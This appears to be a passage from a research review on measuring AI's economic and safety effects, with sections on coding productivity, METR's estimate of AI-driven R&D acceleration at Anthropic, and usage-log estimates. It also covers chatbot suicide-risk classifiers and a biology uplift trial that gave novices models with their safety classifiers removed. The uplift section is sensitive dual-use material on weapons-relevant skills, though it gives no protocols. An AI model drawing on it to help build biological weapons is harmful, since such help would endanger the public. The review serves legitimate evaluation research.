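Chen and Stratton argue that the timing of adoption is close to accidental, because security checks, legal approval and pilots take much longer at some firms than at others. This is plausible for the delay between a decision and the start of use, but less convincing for the decision itself, since a firm planning a major product has more reason to buy coding agents. That bias would probably exaggerate the gain in output, yet they found little gain. A more serious limitation is that agents are recent, and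 some of the extra code may have reached customers after March 2026.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) follows a company that told its developers to double their output with AI. A developer's pull requests rose by about 12% when they started using AI and doubled only after roughly nine months of use. Each reviewer then handled about twice as many changes, automated checks covered more of the code than people did, and human reviewers increasingly approved changes without comment. Developers chose when and how much to use AI, so keener ones may account for part of the gain. Pull request counts also don't show whether the lighter review let more faults through.

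Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, found the same pattern among more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. With autocomplete and both kinds of agent (those that work alongside the developer and those that work alone), commits rose by 180%, the number of projects developers worked on by 50%, and releases of finished software by 30%.

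People tend to try a coding tool when they are about to write a lot of code, which would make any tool look effective. Demirer and colleagues therefore matched each adopter with a developer who had been equally active over 12 weeks and was also active on the matching date. They also ran the analysis on coding tools without AI as a placebo test, because an apparent rise in output from those tools would have meant that the method was measuring busy periods.

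The matched developers came from the same calendar week one year earlier, because by 2026 many apparent non-users were using AI privately. MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* describes the 30% rise in releases as relative to "developers who didn't use AI", without mentioning the difference in year. The 30% could therefore include the effect of anything else that made programmers more active from one year to the next.

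Demirer and colleagues explain the smaller gains in finished software with a model in which code and human work are poor substitutes for each other. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25, where 0 would mean that extra code is useless without extra human work. If code and human work have equal weight, this gives

output = (½ × code⁻³ + ½ × human work⁻³)^(−1/3)

with both inputs starting at 1. Doubling the code raises output by 21%. Even unlimited code would raise it by only 26%, unless people also did more of the remaining work or AI took it over.

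The researchers also checked four app marketplaces. The number of new apps increased in most of them, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not. The increase in releases therefore does not by itself show that users benefited.

In all the studies, finished software has grown less than code, but estimates of the growth in code differ. For assistants or autocomplete, the estimated rise in commits is 9% in Chen and Stratton's firms and about 40% among Demirer's developers. *AI and jobs* (2025), a review, describes an analysis that found a rise of only 2.4%. Part of the gap between the first two estimates arises because Chen and Stratton count everyone at a firm that has adopted the tool, including people who never open it, while Demirer and colleagues count only people who started to use it.

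### Pay, hours and young workers

If AI lets people finish their work faster, their pay or hours might change. Humlum and Vestergaard (2026), in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, looked for such changes in Denmark by linking surveys about chatbot use to official records of earnings and hours. Most employers in exposed occupations had adopted chatbot initiatives, and workers reported productivity benefits and new tasks. But two years after ChatGPT's launch, difference-in-differences estimates showed no effect on earnings or recorded hours, and ruled out effects larger than 2% for both workers and workplaces.

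This result is strong evidence against large early changes in pay but weak evidence about productivity. Fortune (2025), covering an earlier stage of the Danish research, reported that workers saved 3% of their time on average and received only 3% to 7% of their productivity gains as higher pay. Multiplying these figures gives a pay rise of 0.1% to 0.2%, which is too small to distinguish from zero in the records.

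Difference-in-differences also misses any effect that adopters and non-adopters share. If chatbots lowered pay by 5% for all translators in a country, users and non-users alike, the estimated effect would be zero. The Danish results also cover only the period before coding agents became common.

An average for all workers can also hide harm to a small group, such as people looking for their first job. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Ruyu Chen (2025) began a dispute about this group with *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, a study of American payroll records. They found that employment of people aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 13% relative to the least exposed, while employment of older workers in the same occupations held steady or grew.

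American employers faced other changes at about the same time. The Federal Reserve raised interest rates sharply from March 2022, technology companies stopped hiring after expanding too fast in the pandemic, and a tax change made software development more expensive. Brynjolfsson and his co-authors compared workers within the same firm in the same month, which removes any shock that affects all of a firm's staff equally. They also found the pattern when they excluded technology firms and computing jobs. These checks make it hard to attribute the whole pattern to the technology industry's troubles.

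The strongest rival explanation is a hiring slowdown that affects some occupations within a firm more than others. A hypothetical firm has 100 programmers aged 22 to 25. Each year 24 of them turn 26, and the firm normally hires 24 graduates to replace them. One year it hires only 12 because it took on too many programmers during the pandemic, but it hires receptionists as usual. The number of young programmers falls by 12% relative to the number of young receptionists, and no older programmer loses a job. The payroll records would look much the same if AI had replaced the graduates.

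Timing and firm-level hiring records could separate these explanations. A decline that began in spring 2022 cannot be an effect of ChatGPT, which OpenAI released that November. Exposure scores describe what AI could do in an occupation, not whether an employer uses it, so a second test is to compare young people's hiring at firms that adopted AI with their hiring at similar firms that did not.

Chen and Stratton's records, which run to March 2026, come close to the second kind. After firms adopted agents, their total employment showed no detectable change, and the data rule out a fall of more than 2.9%. For engineers alone, the data rule out only a fall of more than 13.8%. Both figures cover all ages, so they could miss a decline among young workers. If one engineer in ten is under 26, a 13% drop in the number of engineers that age would reduce the engineering staff by 1.3%, which is too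 small to show up in either estimate. The decline in young people's employment in occupations exposed to AI is well documented, but how much of it AI caused is still an open question.

### Bans and outages

A natural experiment is an event outside the researchers' control that changes who has AI for reasons unrelated to those people's work. On 31 March 2023, Italy's data-protection authority announced a ban on ChatGPT, and Italians lost access for about four weeks. Italian programmers did not choose when they lost access, so a comparison between them and programmers elsewhere is easier to interpret than one between firms that bought AI and firms that didn't.

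Kreitmeir and Raschky (2024), in *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI*, compared the daily output of GitHub users in Italy and other European countries before and after Italy announced its ban on ChatGPT. They found no significant overall effect on the quantity or quality of Italian users' work. Less experienced users did more and better work without ChatGPT, perhaps because the 2023 version often gave them faulty code on complex tasks.

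The study's design is strong because the ban was sudden, but its results depend on the period and the measure used. An earlier analysis by the same researchers, *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023), found that Italian developers' output fell by about half in the first two business days and then recovered. *Beyond Code* (2025) compared Italian developers with those in France and Portugal before, during and after the ban and estimated that access to ChatGPT raised productivity by 6.4%.

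During the ban, Italians could still reach ChatGPT through a virtual private network (VPN), which hides a user's location, and GitHub Copilot remained available. The average also includes programmers who had never used ChatGPT, so it understates the effect on those who lost access.

Researchers can study service outages in the same way. Few people can prepare for an outage, but it may last only an hour or two, and programmers can postpone their work until the service returns. Output then falls during the outage and rises the next morning, so researchers have to count it over several days.

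### Comparing a company with its own past

Sometimes no comparison group exists. Every leading AI developer uses AI in its own research, so no similar company without AI can show how fast models would have improved otherwise. Researchers can instead project a company's earlier trend forward and use that as the counterfactual.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) used this method. METR staff spent eleven weeks examining internal data and interviewed about fifteen employees. They measured progress with a composite score from many benchmarks, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, and calculated

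acceleration = yearly gain since October 2025 ÷ yearly gain from March 2024 to October 2025

The result was 1.9, with a confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. According to Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, that interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. When METR changed its assumption about how task difficulty is distributed, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of the alternative assumptions fitted the data about equally well. The estimate also depends on the choice of models, and adding recent unreleased ones raised it from about 1.7 to 1.9, according to Mowshowitz (2026) in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

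The denominator, the earlier rate of improvement, is the weakest part of the calculation. Suppose the index rose by 10 points a year in the earlier period and by 19 afterwards, a ratio of 1.9. If Anthropic had an unusually slow spell before October 2025 and its normal pace was 13.5 points, the ratio would be 1.4. This is a real possibility, because Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR's estimate fell to 1.4 when it included models from all developers. METR offers two possible explanations, that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or that its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other developers' models.

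Most of METR's team still concluded that progress on well-specified tasks was about twice as fast as before, though a factor of 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised them. They relied partly on evidence that is not public. The published figures alone support some acceleration but do not establish a doubling.

### What the 80% share rests on

A trend can speed up for reasons other than AI, and METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI. This share matters because one threshold in Anthropic's safety policy requires both a doubling of progress and a plausible link to AI, as Cotra explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026). Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, believes that Anthropic has crossed that threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) calls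 it plausible that the company's models of July 2026 had already crossed an early warning threshold.

METR confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute as an alternative cause. But it thought that causes other than AI had probably contributed a lot in late 2025, and one researcher said hiring was probably the biggest factor in the speed-up. The 80% figure therefore depends on a judgement that AI became the main cause during 2026. Cotra notes that Anthropic redacted METR's reasons for believing this.

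Cotra's calculation offers some indirect support, but it assumes that AI caused the doubling of progress and estimates only how large a speed-up that would require. New ideas are only one source of progress and researchers' labour is only one input to new ideas, so doubling overall progress would require AI to speed up labour by about 4 to 9 times at first, and perhaps 10 times by now. Anthropic's staff gave a similar figure in informal polls, saying that AI made them about 12 times as fast. However, METR treated the polls as very loose evidence, and the programmers in its 2025 trial believed they were faster with AI when they were slower.

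The most serious challenge to the 80% concerns the computing power that researchers use for experiments, which is separate from the power used to train the final models. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses the model

software progress = labour^0.55 × R&D compute^0.45

If AI doubles what researchers can do, they have twice as many ideas to test, so the company has a strong incentive to double its R&D compute as well. Labour then gets 55% of the credit for the acceleration. Multiplying this by METR's 80% gives AI 44% of the credit.

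Tadepalli's argument assumes that Anthropic could expand its R&D compute that quickly at a reasonable cost. If chips were scarce, the company would have bought fewer and AI's share would be higher. But even if Tadepalli is right about the compute, METR's figure is not necessarily wrong, because the two answers can refer to different counterfactuals. In Tadepalli's model, with labour and R&D compute both doubled, progress is 2 times the old rate:

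| What would have happened without AI | Progress without AI | Effect of AI |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic would not have added the compute | 1 | 2 times |
| Anthropic would have added the compute anyway | 2^0.45 = 1.37 | 1.46 times |

AI caused the whole doubling if Anthropic added the compute only because AI gave researchers more to test, and less of it if Anthropic would have bought the chips anyway. A government considering limits on R&D compute needs to know how much progress would slow with AI but without the extra chips. Neither row gives this figure, but in the same model progress would be 2^0.55, or 1.46, times the old rate.

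Outsiders can't work out which case is closer to the truth. Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks. Anthropic said these details could help other developers go faster. That concern is reasonable, but the redactions meant that the company under assessment decided what readers could check. METR was free to disclose that redactions had occurred and whether its findings depended on them. METR took no payment but accepted free use of Anthropic's models, and it disclosed that one team member had received and declined a job offer from the company.

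The 80% is therefore an informed opinion from people who saw more than anyone else outside Anthropic, and it deserves more weight than a guess but less than a measurement. Monthly figures for R&D compute since 2024 would let others test Tadepalli's explanation. Anthropic could also randomly choose which research teams get each new internal model a few weeks early, although a team that found a better training method would probably share it with the others, which would weaken the comparison.

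## Turning usage logs into estimates of benefit and harm

AI companies' usage logs record what people asked an AI system to do, which payrolls and code repositories do not. Logs cover far more kinds of work than any trial, and companies can analyse them within days. But they never record what would have happened without the AI system, such as how long a contract would have taken to draft, so anyone who estimates benefit or harm from logs has to make an assumption about that.

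### From a conversation to a category

Companies can protect users' privacy by having a model read the conversations instead of a person. Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026) describes one such tool, Anthropic Insights (formerly Clio). The tool draws a random sample of conversations, and the model Claude answers a fixed list of questions about each one, such as what task the user is working on. Software counts the multiple-choice answers and groups similar open-ended answers into clusters, and Claude writes a short description of each cluster. Researchers see only the descriptions and the counts.

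The tool also drops any cluster with too few conversations or users. This protects people with unusual problems, but it can hide rare harms. If the minimum were 50 users and a chatbot gave 40 people in the sample the same dangerous advice about a rare disease, that advice might never appear in the results.

In spring 2026, groups at Stanford, Oxford and METR each used the tool to study about 250,000 conversations. Privacy specialists at Imperial College London then spent two weeks trying to identify users from the results and failed. But the tool's privacy protection also makes mistakes hard to find. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* explains that a badly worded question can put conversations into misleading categories, and that nobody can read the conversations to check.

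Questions about harm are especially risky because Claude will find a fault in every conversation if it is asked what Claude did wrong and given no way to answer "nothing". The instructions for describing clusters also favour descriptions that clearly name harmful behaviour. Anthropic therefore warns against using open-ended clusters to measure how common a harm is, and recommends multiple-choice questions instead. In an earlier check, about 3% of conversations did not clearly fit their cluster's description, but the check covered only conversation topics, not judgements about Claude's behaviour or users' feelings.

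Some categories can be checked against other records. When Anthropic had a model label coding sessions, automatic records showed code changes in more than 90% of the sessions labelled as creating or modifying code. The records confirm what happened in the session, but not whether anyone needed the code.

### Estimating the time saved

Tamkin and McCrory (2025), in *Estimating AI productivity gains from Claude conversations*, turned such categories into an estimate for the whole American economy. They work at Anthropic, and their study became part of the Anthropic Economic Index, a series of reports on how people use Claude. They sampled 100,000 conversations and had Claude estimate two times for each. One was how long a competent professional would have needed without AI. The other was how long the user had spent, including reading, thinking and any relevant work outside the conversation.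 They then calculated

time saved = 1 − (time with AI ÷ time without AI)

By these estimates, the work in an average conversation would have taken about 90 minutes without AI, and AI reduced that time by about 80%. Savings varied widely by task. Curriculum planning took users 11 minutes instead of the 4.5 hours Claude estimated it would take without AI, a saving of 96%, but checking diagnostic images took only 20% less time.

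Tamkin and McCrory tested how well Claude estimates the time tasks take people without AI, using 1,000 software tasks for which developers had recorded the actual time. Claude saw only each task's title and description. Its estimates had a rank correlation of 0.44 with the actual times, close to the 0.50 that developers achieved with much more information.

That result shows that Claude can roughly tell long tasks from short ones, but not that it gets their length right. Suppose a task takes 100 minutes without AI and 40 minutes with it, a saving of 60%. If Claude doubles every unaided time, it will estimate 200 minutes and a saving of 80%, but the correlation will not change. Claude did tend to overestimate in the test. The test did not cover the time people spent working with AI, or any work other than software.

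### From tasks to the economy

To get from single tasks to the economy, researchers weight each saving by the task's share of all paid work:

gain ≈ sum over all tasks of (task share × proportional saving)

A task's share is the fraction of national wages earned by workers in an occupation, multiplied by the fraction of their time those workers spend on the task. In a hypothetical economy, programmers earn 10% of all wages and spend 40% of their time writing code, so coding has a share of 4%. Office staff earn 20% of wages and spend 15% of their time drafting documents, so drafting has a share of 3%.

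| Task | Task share | Time saved | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing code | 4% | 80% | 3.2% |
| Drafting documents | 3% | 50% | 1.5% |
| Everything else | 93% | 0% | 0% |
| Whole economy | 100% | | 4.7% |

AI therefore saves 4.7% of all working time. If the whole gain arrives evenly over ten years, it adds about 0.5 percentage points to annual productivity growth.

Tamkin and McCrory replaced the proportional saving in this formula with the natural logarithm of (time without AI ÷ time with AI), which gives larger results. An 80% saving makes people 5 times as fast, and ln 5 is 1.61, about twice the proportional saving of 0.8. In the invented economy, the gain becomes 0.04 × 1.61 + 0.03 × 0.69, or 8.5%.

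The two versions differ in what they assume people do with the time they save. The proportional version counts only the hours saved on the old amount of work. The logarithmic version assumes that programmers still spend 40% of their time on code and so write five times as much of it. It also assumes that the extra code has value, though each addition is worth less than the last.

The logarithmic version gave an increase in US labour productivity of 1.8% a year for ten years, which would double the rate of growth since 2019. If AI saved 80% of the time on every affected task, the increase would imply that AI could speed up about 11% of all paid work (0.18 ÷ 1.61). Counting only the hours saved on that 11% would give about 0.9% a year.

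Tamkin and McCrory also assumed that everyone in the economy would adopt AI within ten years and that the models of 2025 would not improve. If adoption took five years, the same total gain would be about 3.6% a year instead of 1.8%. They call the result an exercise rather than a prediction, but many readers will take the 1.8% as a forecast.

In January 2026, Anthropic (2026) repeated the analysis with a million conversations and again got 1.8 percentage points a year. This does not independently confirm the first estimate, because the researchers counted only tasks that appeared at least 200 times, a cut-off they had chosen to reproduce the earlier result. Including every task that appeared at least 15 times would have raised the figure to about 5 points. The cut-off has such a large effect because the method applies the full saving from each included task across the whole economy, even if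 very few of the people who do that task use AI.

### Failed tasks and checking time

The first estimate also assumed that Claude always succeeded. For the January report, Claude judged whether each task had succeeded, and the researchers multiplied the time savings by the success rates. About two-thirds of tasks on Claude.ai succeeded, which lowered the estimate from 1.8 to 1.2 points a year. Success rates were lower for businesses using Claude through its programming interface (API), and the estimate based on their use fell to 1.0. A later section discusses providers grading their own models.

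Even the lower figures leave out some of the time lost when an attempt fails. Suppose a task takes 60 minutes by hand and 12 minutes with AI, but one in three AI attempts fails and the user then does the task by hand.

| What the calculation includes | Average time with AI | Time saved |
|---|---|---|
| Every attempt succeeds | 12 minutes | 80% |
| A third fail, and failed attempts take no time | 28 minutes | 53% |
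| Failed attempts take 12 minutes | 32 minutes | 47% |
| The user also checks every answer for 10 minutes | 42 minutes | 30% |

Anthropic's adjustment resembles the second row. Claude cannot observe how long a user spends checking a legal citation after the chat, so it can only guess at the checking time in the last row. Tamkin and McCrory acknowledge this problem and note that randomised trials have typically found smaller time savings than theirs, from 56% to below zero.

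Work that AI does not speed up can also limit the gain. A teacher who plans lessons faster still spends the same hours in class. When Anthropic assumed that tasks within a job were poor substitutes for each other (an elasticity of 0.5), its estimate fell to 0.7–0.9 points, or 0.6–0.8 after allowing for failures. If workers could easily shift towards the tasks that AI speeds up most, the estimate would rise to 2.2–2.6 points before allowing for failures. Researchers cannot tell from logs which assumption is right, because logs contain only the work that people brought to the AI.

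### Work that nobody would otherwise have done

An estimate of time saved assumes that people would have done the same work by hand. METR's *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026) tested how misleading this assumption can be, using 5,305 sessions that seven METR staff ran with the agent Claude Code in January 2026. A model estimated how long an experienced engineer would have needed for the successful work in each session. The study measured the time spent with AI by counting ten-minute periods in which the person typed at least one message, which is better evidence than a model's estimate of that time.

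The estimated speed-ups ranged from about 1.5 times for one person to 13 times for another. METR treats these as soft upper limits. In 34 sessions that also had human time estimates, the model's estimates were usually longer. When several staff members estimated their own speed-ups, all their estimates were below the model's central estimate.

Work that people would not have done without AI widens the gap. Of eight code changes that one staff member examined, the equivalent of 3.5 were work of this kind, and they made up about 47% of the estimated time that all eight would have taken without AI. METR also cites an internal Anthropic survey in which such work was 27% of the work done with Claude.

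Suppose an engineer spends four hours with an agent on coding that would take 16 hours by hand, then four hours in meetings. Without AI, all of that would have taken 20 hours, so the engineer is 2.5 times as productive. If 47% of the coding would not have happened otherwise and is worth nothing, the figure falls to about 1.6. The true figure is between the two, because the engineer presumably wanted the extra code, but not enough to spend 7.5 hours writing it by hand. Epoch AI, a research group that estimated the human effort behind AI-assisted code, likewise describes its result as an upper bound, because engineers without AI "would build less, or build differently".

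The same problem affects Anthropic's estimates for other occupations. If a tenant asks Claude to explain a lease, the method values the conversation as legal work by a competent professional, say two hours of a lawyer's time. But without Claude, the tenant might have signed the lease after a quick web search instead of hiring a lawyer. In that case, the conversation saved no lawyer's time, and its benefit to the tenant could be large or small.

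### What later reports add

Later Economic Index reports show more clearly who uses Claude and what they make with it. Anthropic (2026) studied use in February 2026 and, according to the trade publication PPC Land, found that people who had used Claude for at least six months succeeded more often than newer users, even after adjusting for task, model and country. The longer-term users may have learned to use Claude better, but the same pattern would appear if people who got poor results stopped using it within the first six months.

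A later Anthropic report linked survey answers from about 9,700 people to samples of their own sessions. Of these people, 86% reported gains in speed, 82% in the range of work they could do and 69% in quality. Managers made up 23% of the respondents, but only 4% of sessions matched management tasks, so managers evidently use Claude for other kinds of work. This shows a weakness in the earlier method, because the type of task in a log is a poor guide to who did the task and what their time was worth.

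The survey cannot replace a comparison group. Only Claude users could answer, and the researchers excluded people with fewer than five sessions, so the survey probably missed most people who had found Claude useless. Women made up only 12% of the sample. Those who did answer may also have overestimated their gains, as the programmers in METR's first trial did.

In the survey, people who handed whole tasks to Claude and people who worked with it step by step were equally likely to report learning more. This is mildly reassuring, but Anthropic notes that it does not rule out a loss of skill. Testing for such a loss would require an exam taken without AI, as in the trial of patent lawyers.

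METR's study of Claude Code logs may provide a stronger test of the estimates. The logs cover the periods before and after a new model's release, so METR can compare the two. In early results, newer models saved more time, and Claude's estimates correlated with completion times from an earlier study of developers. But people may bring harder or less valuable tasks to a better model, so the comparison does not isolate the model's effect.

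### Estimating research speed from code volume

Researchers can avoid estimating the length of each task if they start from total output. In July 2026, Kwa, the METR researcher, used a figure that Anthropic had published about its own staff. In the second quarter of 2026, they added 8 times as much code per person per day as in 2021–2024. Kwa assumed that they had spent half of their time coding before AI and that AI did nothing to speed up the rest of their work. With a standard economic model (Cobb–Douglas), the increase in a researcher's total output is

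U = M^β = 8^0.5 ≈ 2.8

where M is the increase in code and β is the share of time spent coding before AI. The exponent reflects diminishing returns. Eight times as much code is worth less than eight times as much research, because a researcher also has to decide what to test and interpret the results.

Unlike the GitHub analysis in the previous section, Kwa's estimate barely depends on how well code and other work substitute for each other, because he assumes that researchers move their time to wherever it is most useful.

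| Elasticity between code and other work | Speed-up in coding needed for 8 times the code | Share of time now spent coding | Total output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (poor substitutes) | 23 times | 17% | 2.75 times |
| 1 | 8 times | 50% | 2.83 times |
| 2 (good substitutes) | 4.8 times | 83% | 2.91 times |

If code is a poor substitute for other work, researchers would spend less time on it as it became faster to produce. They could write eight times as much code only if AI made coding extremely fast, which would free many hours for other work. If code is a good substitute, they would spend most of the day coding, so a smaller speed-up would be enough. When code output has risen about eightfold, these differences nearly cancel, and the estimated overall gain is similar in both cases.

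The result depends much more on the share of time spent coding, which Kwa chose after asking colleagues what seemed reasonable. U would be 1.9 if that share was 30% and 4.3 if it was 70%.

Kwa also lists reasons why the new code may be worth less than the old, one of which is that AI may write more lines to do the same thing. His rough central estimate from METR's 2025 trial is 1.83 times as many lines, which would reduce the eightfold increase to 4.4-fold and U to 2.1. He doubts that longer code explains most of the rise, because code per person went from 2.5 to 5.8 times the old level between the last quarter of 2025 and the first quarter of 2026, when AI was already writing most of the code.

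Staff may also write barely useful code, such as code that draws a diagram of how a project's tasks depend on each other. Kwa suggests such code might be only 5% to 20% as valuable as normal code. And staff may write more code because coding has become fun, which would violate the assumption that they spend their time where it is most useful.

Kwa thinks each problem would have to be very large to bring U below 2, and prefers a central estimate of about 2.5. That confidence seems too high, because moderate problems can combine. If half of the new code is worth a tenth as much as normal code, the eightfold increase becomes 4.4-fold. If the code is also 1.83 times as long as it needs to be, the increase is only 2.4-fold, and U is about 1.55. But AI probably also helps with reading, planning and analysis, which would raise the estimate. Others at METR disagree with Kwa's assumptions and conclusion.

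U measures researchers' output rather than the company's progress. With the previous section's labour exponent of 0.55, 2.83 times the research labour would make progress about 1.8 times as fast (2.83^0.55). Anthropic could narrow the range considerably by publishing how its researchers divide their time and having reviewers rate a random sample of code changes from before and after the researchers started using AI.

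### How common are conversations about suicide?

Logs can also show how often people bring serious problems to a chatbot. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) estimated that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, and that 0.05% of messages contain explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thoughts or intent. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* reports more than 900 million weekly users, and 0.15% of 900 million is 1.35 million people.

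For something this rare, small errors by the classifier, the software that flags conversations, matter a great deal. Its sensitivity is the share of real cases that it flags. Its specificity is the share of other cases that it correctly leaves alone. OpenAI's announcement gives neither number, so suppose that sensitivity is 90%, specificity is 99.5% and the true prevalence is 0.15%. Among a million users:

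- 1,500 really show signs of suicidal intent, and the classifier flags 1,350 of them.
- 998,500 do not, and the classifier wrongly flags 0.5% of them, or about 4,990.

Of about 6,340 flagged users, 79% are false alarms, or about four in five. The observed rate is 0.634%, more than four times the true one. If researchers know the classifier's error rates, they can correct for this:

true prevalence = (observed + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

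Here this gives (0.00634 + 0.995 − 1) ÷ (0.9 + 0.995 − 1), or 0.0015, the correct 0.15%.

The correction works only if the error rates are known very precisely. Suppose instead that 0.15% is the observed rate, before correction, and sensitivity is still 90%.

| Specificity | True prevalence | People per week among 900 million |
|---|---|---|
| 99.90% | 0.056% | 0.5 million |
| 99.95% | 0.111% | 1.0 million |
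| 99.99% | 0.156% | 1.4 million |

Specificity could not be as low as 99.5% here, because false alarms alone would exceed 0.15%. The top and bottom rows differ by less than a tenth of a percentage point in specificity, yet one estimate is nearly three times the other. To measure specificity that finely, reviewers would have to check tens of thousands of conversations that contain no sign of suicidal intent. Reading a random sample of the flagged conversations and counting the real cases would take far less work, though reviewers would also need to search unflagged ones for missed cases.

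Counting users rather than messages makes false alarms more common. If the classifier wrongly flags one harmless message in 10,000 and its errors are independent, someone who sends 50 messages a week has about a 0.5% chance of being wrongly flagged at least once that week. Heavy users would appear to be at greater risk simply because they write more.

Outsiders can test for missed cases by posing as users. Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*, published in October 2026, reports that testers explicitly discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen new accounts linked to parents, and no parent received an alert. This is a serious failure of the alerts, but triggering an alert may require stronger evidence than the classifier behind the 0.15% figure does, so the test doesn't show what share of cases that classifier misses.

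### From prevalence to effect

Even a perfect count of these conversations would not show whether ChatGPT makes people more or less suicidal. People may turn to it because they are already in distress. The share of users who mention suicide could be the same whether ChatGPT talked 10,000 users a week out of an attempt or pushed 10,000 towards one. A rise in that share would be just as ambiguous, since people may confide more in a chatbot as they come to trust it.

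OpenAI also reports that a model update cut by an estimated 65% the rate of responses that fell short of its guidelines on self-harm and suicide. This figure measures how well responses follow the guidelines, and the announcement includes no test of whether better responses prevent deaths. Clinicians who rated responses to sensitive conversations agreed 71% to 77% of the time, so what counts as a good response is partly a matter of judgement.

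To estimate harm, researchers would have to link logs, with users' consent, to records of what happened later, such as hospital and death records. They could then see whether people who discussed suicide with a chatbot went on to need emergency care. Linked records are much more useful when randomly chosen users get a new safeguard first.

Suppose OpenAI randomly gave half of its consenting, previously flagged users a new version that connects them to a crisis line more quickly. If 1.0% of those with the old version and 0.9% of those with the new one needed emergency care within a month, detecting the difference would take about 148,000 people per group, according to the sample-size formula used for the Kenyan trial. Few clinical studies could recruit that many people, but a company with hundreds of millions of users might.

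False alarms make such a trial larger. If only one in five flagged users is really at risk, and all the emergencies occur among these users, the safeguard has lowered the emergency rate among them from 5% to 4.5%. A trial that could enroll only these users would need about 28,000 per group, roughly a fifth as many as a trial of everyone flagged.

Anthropic's tool draws a new random sample for each study. This protects people's privacy by making them harder to identify, but it also prevents researchers from following them over time. The company's survey shows that Anthropic can link sessions to other information about the same person, so a study of later health is technically possible. But the results would apply only to people who agree to the link, and those in the deepest distress may be the least likely to agree.

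## Uplift trials for dangerous misuse

To study how AI could help someone build a biological weapon, researchers measure uplift on harmless tasks that need some of the same skills. They can't rely on clinical trials or usage logs, which measure things that happen often enough to count, because biological attacks are very rare and no researcher could let one happen.

Uplift trials usually recruit novices, since the main worry is that AI could replace years of training. One group gets AI and the internet, and the other gets the internet alone. A would-be attacker already has a search engine, so only the help that AI gives beyond it counts as uplift. Assessors judge the results without knowing who had AI, and the trials use materials that pose little risk.

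Until recently, such trials were few and small. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) compared seven AI companies and found that only Anthropic had reported one. In that trial, groups of 8 to 10 people spent up to two days writing a plan for acquiring a bioweapon.

### Eight weeks in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest trial so far, which took place in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, from June to August 2025. The non-profit Active Site recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with at most two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use AI and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. The AI group could use the leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, without the classifiers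 that normally block dangerous requests.

Participants had 39 sessions of four hours each. Their three core tasks were to keep human cells alive, assemble pieces of DNA, and produce a harmless virus that cannot multiply on its own. Together these resemble the work of building a virus from its genetic sequence. The laboratory provided equipment and materials, but participants had to work out for themselves what to use and how.

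Participants labelled their samples with secret codes, and two couriers mixed the samples from both groups before the assessors saw them. The researchers registered the main outcome, completion of all three core tasks, before participants began work.

| Task | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Handling small volumes of liquid (warm-up) | 82% | 78% |
| Growing cells (core) | 69% | 55% |
| Assembling DNA (core) | 16% | 18% |
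| Producing the harmless virus (core) | 18% | 12% |
| Measuring RNA (extension) | 10% | 7% |
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% |

The main result, in the last row, is that 4 of 77 people completed the core tasks with AI and 5 of 76 did so without it (P = 0.759). If AI made no difference, a result at least this favourable to AI would occur about 76% of the time. The differences on individual tasks were not statistically significant either, though the difference for growing cells came close (P = 0.059).

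### Too few completions

Nine completions are too few to support a firm conclusion. If two more people with AI had finished, the AI group would have had the higher success rate, 7.8% compared with 6.6%. The confidence interval for the ratio of the two success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with anything from AI cutting novices' chances by about three-quarters to making them 2.6 times as high.

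Hong and colleagues chose the size of their trial by assuming success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. So few participants succeeded that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. By the formula used for the Kenyan trial, an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 6.6% to 13.2% would require about 640 participants, four times as many as Hong and colleagues had.

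The researchers therefore added a Bayesian analysis, which estimates how probable each size of effect is. It pools all five tasks and assumes that AI's effects on them are related, so the clearer results on easy tasks inform the estimates for hard ones. The analysis estimated that AI multiplied the chance of completing the core tasks by 1.32 (95% interval 0.69 to 2.35), with a 78% probability that AI helped at all. For a typical further task of this kind, the estimate was 1.42 (0.74 to 2.62).

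The estimate for the core tasks moved from 0.79 to 1.32 because the many successes on easier tasks outweigh the nine completions. That shift is reasonable if AI helps similarly with every task, but the AI group did slightly worse at assembling DNA. The researchers also chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished. The result is decent evidence against a very large effect and weak evidence for a small one.

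There were other signs that AI helped. People with AI succeeded at growing cells about six days sooner. The AI group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked, though this is weaker evidence than it sounds because the steps follow one another. If AI gets five more people to start a task and they then drop out at the usual rate, the AI group will be ahead at every later step. In a model that accounts for the order of the steps, the probability that AI helped people get further is between 81% and 96%, depending on the task.

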